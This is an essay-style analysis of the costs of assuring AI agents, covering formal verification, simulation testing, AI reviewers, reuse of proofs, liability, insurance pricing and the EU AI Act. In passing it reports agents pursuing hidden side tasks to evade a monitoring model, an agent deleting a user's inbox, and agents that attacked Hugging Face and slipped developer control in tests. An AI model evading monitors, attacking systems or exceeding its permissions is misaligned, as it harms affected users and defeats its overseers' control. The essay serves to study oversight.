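The definitions used in a proof must also match the real machine, and checking this takes some ordinary testing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 test cases on an emulator, a physical board and a simulated chip, and found 35 discrepancies with their model.

AI can write specifications too, but less reliably than it writes proofs. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, asked models to turn 581 programming problems into formal specifications. The best model succeeded on 77.8% of them. In the paper's simplified example of a typical mistake, a program must find the first position of a number in a list, but the specification accepts any position where the number occurs. A proof assistant will then certify a program that returns a later position.

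People therefore remain part of the process. *Vero* (2026), which introduced the set of 43 repositories, reports that people reviewed every specification because the automatic audit couldn't establish that the specifications had the right meaning. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes 20 economics and computing papers that AI had fully translated into Lean. People had checked few of the translations against the originals, and the paper calls this check the expensive part. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right.

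Proof works better for verifying the limits around an agent in an open setting than for verifying its judgement, because such an agent rarely has a complete specification. A company can state precisely that the agent must never pay more than the invoice, but it can't define exactly what makes a supplier reliable or list every way an email could offend a customer.

The xv6 project includes such a limit, a sandbox that prevents a program from opening or deleting files. The theorem covers any program run inside it. The proof would take the same effort whether the program was a calculator or an AI agent choosing its own actions, so the exponent b is zero for this kind of limit. But a program inside the sandbox can still print a fake command prompt to fool the user. Similarly, a payment agent restricted to approved suppliers can still pay the wrong one.

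*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) suggests a related approach for systems that engineers can't fully verify in advance. A monitor watches the system and switches to a safer alternative when necessary. The engineers then have to verify the monitor, which should be simpler than the system.

### Simulating the dangerous moments

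Driverless cars have no complete specification, so their makers rely heavily on testing. Most test miles reveal little because nothing dangerous happens. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, a 2023 paper in Nature by Shuo Feng and others, describes an attempt to remove the uneventful parts. It reports that the method measured safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulated driving does.

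The method relies on a statistical technique called importance sampling. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the driverless car crashes in 1% of those cases. It then crashes once in a million trips, and testers would need 100 million ordinary trips to see about 100 crashes. If they instead make another car cut in on every trip, they will see 100 crashes in 10,000 trips. They then divide the crash rate by 10,000, because real drivers cut in that much less often:

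(100 / 10,000) × (1 / 10,000) = 1 in a million.

The answer is the same with 1/10,000 of the driving. Real traffic is more complicated because the danger depends on what several cars do over many seconds. Feng's team trained AI-controlled cars to choose when to make a dangerous move. They removed the uneventful moments from the training data so that the AI could learn from the few that mattered. They also tested a real car on a track while a computer simulated traffic around it.

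Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a car's death rate would take 8.8 billion miles. If the reported speed-ups applied to deaths, that would shrink to between 88,000 and 8.8 million simulated miles, which is affordable even at the upper end.

But the result depends on knowing how often each danger occurs. If drivers cut in once in 1,000 trips rather than once in 10,000, the true crash rate in the example is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations won't reveal the error. The estimate also omits any danger missing from the simulator. The simulator can also exaggerate a danger. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an AI tester learned to create dense fog, which disabled the simulated car's perception and made the car stop while driving. Whether a real car would do the same depends on its sensors and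 on how well the simulator reproduces fog.

Later research has mostly focused on finding dangerous situations more efficiently. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) guides the learning with "risk fields", which score the danger around a car. A company using either method would still have to pay for evidence that its simulator matches real road conditions.

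The same technique could help test a payment agent. If one invoice in 1,000 is forged, a test using only forgeries collects evidence about them 1,000 times faster. But the company would have to know how common forgeries are, and criminals may send more of them once they find a kind that works.

### AI models as reviewers

AI models can review almost any work, with or without a specification, but they miss some errors. Agarwal and colleagues compared an AI judge with tests that ran each specification on known cases. The judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

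Under the earlier formula, h = e × m, payment software checked by a clerk who misses 1% of errors can make errors 100 times as often as it could without a check. With a reviewer that misses 26%, it can make them only about four times as often. If the AI judge also missed 26% of payment errors, a company that replaced the clerk with it would need 26 times as many clean test runs, or about 78,000 instead of 2,995.

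METR gave agents a second task to carry out alongside their main one, and asked a reviewer model to flag any agent working on the second task. Detection accuracy varied with the relative strength of the reviewer and the agent, so a company should measure its reviewer's miss rate again whenever it upgrades the agent. This repeated measurement adds to the cost of re-assurance.

A stronger reviewer usually costs more, as in grading PaperBench. AI can still be much cheaper than people when there is a lot to read, as in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, though METR's AI agents also made mistakes.

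False alarms can cancel the savings. Suppose an AI reviewer wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 good payments. If a clerk can clear each flag for 50 cents, the false alarms cost $500. If each flag takes half an hour of an expert's time at $100 an hour, they cost $50,000, as much as having the clerk check all 100,000 payments.

Several reviewers may do better than one. While Kaashoek and Zeldovich were verifying xv6, one agent spent two days revising a flawed design. The researchers asked two other agents to review it, and about ten rounds of comments over a few hours exposed problems that no single agent had found. The original agent then finished the proof in about two hours. But models trained in similar ways may miss the same errors. Two reviewers that each miss 26% of errors would together miss 7% if their mistakes were independent, and up to 26% if they overlapped.

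### Reusing old evidence

The seL4 project reduced its verification work by reusing a proof. The first proof showed that the C code matched a simpler, abstract description of the kernel. When the team later wanted to prove that programs can't change data without permission, they proved it about the abstract description and used the first proof to extend the result to the code. This took 7.4 person-months. Klein and colleagues estimate that a direct proof about the code would have taken about ten times as long, which means reuse saved between five and six person-years. The saving is an estimate because nobody attempted the direct proof, but the 7.4 person-months were measured.

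Reuse worked less smoothly for confidentiality, which concerns whether one program can learn another's secrets. That proof took 40.7 person-months, including 18.5 spent changing the abstract description and repairing the earlier proofs. The team still thought reuse had saved many years of work, because it expected a direct proof to take at least 20 person-years.

In modular certification, a supplier proves or tests a component once, and each company that uses it adds evidence only about how the component fits into its own system. Tate and colleagues point out that several certifying bodies can examine the same formal proof independently. But each user has to check that the proof's assumptions hold. The security proofs for the seL4 kernel, for example, assume that its owner has configured it correctly and that devices can't write directly to memory.

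This is harder with AI agents because each company that uses a developer's model gives it different tools, instructions and permissions. The developer can share its test results with all of them, but those results may be much weaker evidence in a new setting, as winter driving was for summer driving in the earlier example.

### Whether cheaper checks reduce spending

In the cost formula F + n × v + m × r, AI-written proofs mainly reduce the fixed cost F and the re-assurance cost r. Accelerated simulation reduces F, and AI reviewers reduce v, the cost of checking each decision. Reuse reduces F for the next product and can reduce r.

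The parts of verification that stay expensive limit the total saving. Suppose a company spends $80,000 on writing proofs and $20,000 on deciding what to prove. If proofs become 40 times cheaper, the total falls from $100,000 to $22,000. Making them another 40 times cheaper would save less than $2,000 more. For agents in open settings, the cost of deciding what to prove is likely to be a larger share of the total from the start.

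Cheaper checks can also lead a company to delegate more. If an AI reviewer cuts the cost of checking a payment from 50 cents to 5, checking 100,000 payments costs $5,000 instead of $50,000. But if the company then lets agents make 1.5 million small decisions that employees used to make, it will spend $75,000 on checking. Spending on checks falls only if the number of decisions grows less than tenfold. A larger bill may still be worthwhile, because the company saves the employees' time.

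Recent projects suggest that people attempt more when verification takes less work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich later verified several programs that run on xv6, then had an agent translate the whole proof from Rocq to Lean. Their proof has about 190 lines for each line of the kernel, compared with 27 for seL4. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a JavaScript engine that agents wrote and verified in four weeks under one researcher's guidance. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that one expert and a group of agents moved a verified compiler to Lean in about six weeks. The expert gave technical direction in only three of 1,071 interactions with the agents, probably because the original compiler already came with its theorems.

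*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes the most direct case that people delegate more to AI when its work is easy to check. Its author directed a group of AI agents that designed a computer chip over weeks of evenings and weekends, with a proof assistant checking their work. He concludes that machine verification is what makes AI development on this scale usable. The paper covers a single project with no comparison, so it can't show how much he would have delegated if checking had been harder.

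## Pricing assurance into the deployment of agents

A company that deploys an agent has to decide how much checking to buy. It can compare its options by adding up everything that one task costs:

cost per task = c + r × h + F/N + q × L × (1 − r × d).

Some of these letters had other meanings in earlier formulas. Here c is the cost of running the agent, r is the share of tasks that a person reviews, and h is the cost of each review. F is the fixed cost of assurance, and N is the number of tasks the agent does before a change forces the company to repeat the fixed assurance work. The agent fails a share q of its tasks, each failure costs L, and reviewers catch a share d of the failures in the tasks they review. The last term covers harm, and without it the cheapest plan would always be to check nothing.

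Reviewing one more task costs h and prevents an average loss of q × d × L. Review therefore pays when

h < q × d × L.

Suppose an agent costs $2 a task to run and fails 1% of the time, and each failure costs $10,000. A review costs $30 and catches 80% of failures. Fixed assurance costs $320,000, the earlier estimate for an eight-run benchmark of nine models, and the company spreads this over 100,000 tasks. All these figures are invented for illustration. The table also covers cases where a failure costs only $1,000 or the agent does only 10,000 tasks before re-assurance.

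| Case | Running | Review | Fixed assurance | Expected loss | Total per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task reviewed | $2 | $30 | $3.20 | $20 | $55.20 |
| No task reviewed | $2 | – | $3.20 | $100 | $105.20 |
| $1,000 loss, every task reviewed | $2 | $30 | $3.20 | $2 | $37.20 |
| $1,000 loss, no task reviewed | $2 | – | $3.20 | $10 | $15.20 |
| 10,000 tasks, every task reviewed | $2 | $30 | $32 | $20 | $84 |
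| 10,000 tasks, no task reviewed | $2 | – | $32 | $100 | $134 |

In the original case, each $30 review prevents $80 of loss, so the company should review everything. If a failure costs $1,000, the same review prevents only $8 of loss, and the company should review nothing. Review is worth its cost only when a failure costs more than $3,750. Doing fewer tasks adds $28.80 to the cost of each one, but this doesn't affect whether review is worthwhile, because the company spends the fixed sum either way. A company that frequently updates its agent faces the same increase as one that gives its agent little work.

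Review also costs more than it saves if the agent's failure rate drops below 0.375%, even if the reviewer still catches the same share of failures. To show that the rate had fallen that far, the company would need about 800 runs without a failure, by the formula for failure-free tests, compared with 299 for a 1% failure rate.

Few companies have tasks that all carry the same risk. Suppose a failure costs $1,000 on nine tasks out of ten and $91,000 on the tenth, which still averages $10,000. Reviewing only the tasks with expensive failures brings the total down to $35.40 a task, almost $20 less than reviewing everything, but the company has to be able to recognise those tasks beforehand.

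*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) applies the same rule to an agent's individual actions. Its software reads the log of what the agent has done so far and intervenes before an action when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the cost of intervening. On 1,000 real logs from programming tasks, this cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. These losses are estimates rather than records of real damage, because nobody has a claims history for AI agents yet. They come from rules that assign a dollar value to each kind of action. Experts accepted 295 of 300 of those values, so the estimates are plausible.

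### What a company can afford to pay for autonomy

Reviewers who check every task still miss failures in 0.2% of tasks. To match this, an agent without a reviewer must fail on no more than 0.2% of tasks. Showing that it does takes about 1,500 runs without a failure, five times as many as before. If the fixed cost of assurance also grows fivefold, it rises to $1.6 million.

| | 100,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
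|---|---|---|
| Reviewed agent, 1% failure rate | $55.20 | $84 |
| Unreviewed agent, 0.2% failure rate | $38 | $182 |

Autonomy saves the company $17.20 a task at the higher volume, even after paying for the extra evidence, but more than doubles the cost at the lower volume. The two arrangements cost the same at about 43,000 tasks. These totals leave out the cost of improving the agent. The larger company could spend up to $1.7 million on improvements before losing its whole saving.

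### When outsiders bear the loss

So far the company has paid for every failure itself. If its agent sends a customer's money to a fraudster, the customer may bear most of the loss. Let s be the share of each loss that the company expects to pay. The company will then buy reviews only if h is less than s × q × d × L.

If the company expects to pay 20% of each loss (s = 20%), a $30 review reduces its average loss by only $16 a task. The company spends $25.20 a task without review and $39.20 with it, so it skips the review. Outsiders then lose an average of $80 a task instead of $16. This incentive drives unverified deployment in the model by Catalini and colleagues. In the example, the company buys reviews only if it expects to pay at least 37.5% of each loss.

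Governments could respond by making companies liable for the harm, making them buy insurance, requiring an assessment before release, or requiring that a fixed share of spending go to safety.

Liability raises s directly. Its main attraction is that it lets the company choose the cheapest way to prevent failures, whether that is reviewing the agent's work, improving the agent or limiting it to small payments. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* (2025), a report on American law, recommends strict liability for some AI harms, under which the company pays whether or not it was careless. Under an ordinary negligence rule, the victim has to show carelessness, which is hard for someone who can't see how the company tested its agent.

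Under strict liability, victims must still show that the agent caused their loss. Li, in *The new liability surface of AI agents*, describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. Reconstructing what the agent had done and why was hard, because agents leave sparse records and may behave differently when someone repeats the task. If victims can prove only a quarter of their losses, the company in the example expects to pay that quarter and keeps skipping reviews. Better logs could therefore make liability more effective, but keeping and reading them adds to assurance costs.

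Victims may also struggle to find someone who will pay. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, expects businesses to blame an agent's developer, and developers to reply that the customer set it up badly or gave it too much access. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for such losses in their contracts. And a company with $1 million in assets can't pay for $10 million of harm, so it has little reason to care about the other $9 million.

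### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. The suit is an early test of whether a developer is liable for failing to control its agents.

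Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights that a community shares.

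The allegations are unproven. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards. If other laboratories have the same problem, a ruling against OpenAI would make weak assurance more expensive for all of them.

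The civil penalties would depend on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, equal to the value of the computing credits METR's investigators used to study the attack. If it counted a million misled customers instead, the total would be $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under court order, which could cost far more than penalties for 80 incidents.

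None of these sums depends directly on the damage to Hugging Face, which says the agents accessed five customer datasets. The suit therefore won't put a value on the loss L in the formula, but it could establish that a company is liable for inadequate testing and monitoring even when an incident does limited harm.

The two claims would also give companies different incentives. A company can reduce the risk of a deception claim by saying less about its safety work, which would leave outsiders with less evidence. Saying less would not protect OpenAI from the nuisance claim, which concerns how it developed and tested its models.

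### Compulsory insurance and the price of cover

Liability often comes too late to help victims when the company responsible has run out of money. Compulsory insurance ensures that someone can pay them. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* compares it with car insurance, which guarantees victims minimum protection and can reward safe drivers with discounts. A company also pays the premium before anything goes wrong, so it learns the price of risky behaviour sooner than it would from a lawsuit.

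Xu and colleagues propose a premium with two parts:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases,

where θ covers the insurer's margin and λ charges for rare, large losses. Take θ as 0.2 and λ as 0.01, which are again invented. The unreviewed agent in the first example has an expected loss of $100 a task. All its failures fall within the worst 5% of tasks, which have an average loss of $2,000, so the premium is $120 + $20, or $140. For the reviewed agent, it is $24 + $4, or $28. A $30 review cuts the premium by $112, so the company will buy it.

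If the insurer charges both companies the same, the incentive disappears. An insured company that drops its reviews saves $30 a task and leaves the insurer with the extra losses. Zhu warns in *Insurance of Agentic AI* (2026) that companies may monitor their agents differently once insured. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, charging every customer the same price for the same AI product made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial customers underpaid by as much as $55,000.

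Insurers are still far from pricing agents by risk. Much of the cover for agents is "silent", meaning that an older policy neither includes nor excludes them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that most insurers' exposure to agents sits in such policies, where nobody has priced it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents and would profit if customers bought separate cover. Even so, older policies have clear gaps. Cyber policies usually pay only after a security breach, but an agent can lose a company money without one. Lockton Re (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that promises warranties the company never offered.

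Insurers have responded partly by excluding AI. Since January 2026, a standard form has let American insurers exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies, according to Rosanes. The broker Willis found that professional liability insurers, whose policies had not mentioned AI, began during 2025 to either explicitly cover or exclude it. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker under traditional cyber policies.

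Exclusions reduce insurers' hidden exposure but leave customers with the losses. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for the US government to help build a market for AI insurance. If a government made cover compulsory while most insurers excluded agents, it would in effect ban many agents.

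A few companies sell dedicated AI policies. AIUC launched in July 2025 with its own safety standard for agents (Fortune, 2025), and it puts a system through thousands of simulated attacks before insuring it. Armilla bases its policies on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a warranty that pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. These examples come from Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, which calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial".

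According to the same article, most technology companies buy a standard policy with an AI clause added. The insurer sets the premium by revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, without testing how the AI behaves. Two companies of the same size would therefore pay about the same premium even if one had a clerk approve every payment and the other let its agent make payments unchecked.

Zhu argues that autonomy should instead be a main factor in the premium, because it affects both how often claims arise and how large they are. An insurer would ask what the agent may do without approval, such as move money or change a live system. The broker Lockton has warned that autonomous transactions could lead insurers to price policies differently as human safeguards become less effective (Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). Zhu's proposal and Lockton's forecast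 don't include premiums for the same agent with and without human approval, and the difference between those premiums would give the market price of that approval.

Insurers also lack a reliable way to turn test results into prices. A model's error rate depends on the test, the model version and the business using it. If the insurer does the testing itself, the result isn't independent. Trout and colleagues think that evaluations and red-teaming can substitute for claims data, since agents change too fast for past claims to stay relevant. But Insurance Thought Leadership cites a June 2026 report by the broker Gallagher Re that found current evaluation methods unfit for setting premiums, because losses happen in use rather than in controlled tests.

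Insurers have even more trouble with failures that hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, costing $10 million, and will almost never see more than 25. If every company uses the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a faulty update that hits them all, the average yearly cost is the same, but about once a century the insurer owes $1 billion. Adding customers doesn't reduce this risk. Trout and colleagues say three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. They suggest government backing and catastrophe bonds, which pass extreme losses to investors, for disasters too large for ordinary insurers.

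### Required assessment and the EU AI Act

A required assessment takes place before an agent can harm anyone and doesn't depend on victims proving their case. But it may measure the wrong things or go out of date when the agent changes. Companies can also pass without having the protections they claim. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, cyber insurers used to ask applicants whether they used a second login step on their accounts. Applicants said yes, but half the time they hadn't set it up properly.

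The European Union's AI Act requires assessment of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions. Their providers must manage risks, control data quality and arrange human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, providers of stand-alone systems in the Act's eight high-risk categories have until December 2, 2027, to comply, 16 months later than planned. Providers of high-risk AI built into regulated products have until August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect as planned on August 2, 2026.

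The European Commission estimates that complying with the EU AI Act will add €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. Song (2026), on the Korean news site Wikitree, gives an estimate of €29,300 per system per year, or €146,500 over five years. If companies pay the Commission's figure only once, that five-year total is more than three times the top of the Commission's range.

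A per-system estimate also can't show the cost of human oversight, which depends on how many decisions people check. For a system that handles 100,000 cases a year, €29,300 is about 29 cents a case. Having a person review every case at €30 each would cost €3 million. A company that checks only a small sample could pay far less under the same rules.

These figures also don't isolate the effect of autonomy. The Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, and therefore by criticality. A program that ranks job applicants for a manager can be high-risk even though the manager makes the decision, while an agent that pays a company's invoices by itself would normally fall outside the Act's categories. Autonomy has some effect, because the Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence the outcome of a decision.

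Critics disagree about whether the postponement went far enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only gives the EU more time. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry finds the EU's changes too slow, while digital-rights groups think they go too far. A better estimate of compliance costs wouldn't settle the dispute, since the two sides also disagree about how much the protection is worth.

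### A fixed share for safety

In 2023 a group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on large AI companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Such a rule is simple, and regulators could apply it without estimating failure rates or losses. It would also pay for research that benefits everyone, which a single company has little reason to fund.

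But the rule measures spending rather than confidence. Companies already record much of their assurance work as engineering or operations, so they could meet a target by relabelling that work as assurance. A company that found a cheaper way to get the same evidence might have to spend the savings on something less useful to stay on target.

A fixed share can also miss the decision that matters. The company in the first example spends $2 a task on running its agent and $3.20 on fixed assurance. Assurance is already 62% of its spending without any reviews, so a one-third rule would change nothing, and the agent would still cause an average loss of $100 a task. If the company did a million tasks with the same total spending on fixed assurance, the share would fall to 14% and the company would break the rule, although the agent would be no more dangerous per task. The proposal for research budgets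 makes more sense for developers of new models, because nobody can yet put the future risks of those models into such a formula.

### Small companies and delayed systems

Fixed assurance costs favour large companies. A cost of $320,000 adds 32 cents a task for a company whose agent does a million tasks and $32 a task for one whose agent does 10,000. If both charge the same price, the smaller company may have to leave the market, even if its agent is just as safe. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply, so it is still only a prediction that they will have this effect.

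The EU's changes simplify the duties of smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Lighter duties cut a small company's costs, but a customer who loses $10,000 loses the same amount whatever the company's size. Modular certification avoids that problem by letting customers reuse a developer's evidence, which shares the fixed cost. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat verification infrastructure as a public good. If public money paid for a common set of test tasks, small companies wouldn't each have to build their own.

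Assurance can also delay a system that is safer than the people it replaces. Suppose people now do 100,000 tasks a year and fail at 2% of them, at a cost of $10,000 per failure. An agent that fails at 1% would prevent $5 million of losses in six months. If testing takes those six months, the delay costs about 16 times as much as the $320,000 for fixed assurance. But if the agent fails at 4%, releasing it untested would add $10 million of losses over the same period. If a test could distinguish the 1% agent from the 4% agent, the delay would be worthwhile when the chance of having the 4% agent is above one in three, before counting the cost of the test.

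Releasing an agent in stages, with people reviewing its work at first, reduces both risks. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* suggests easing the rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future driverless cars, but someone must first pay to show that they are safer.

Too little assurance can also slow adoption. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. Some of their companies might deploy agents sooner if they had better evidence that the agents worked, or an insurer willing to cover failures.
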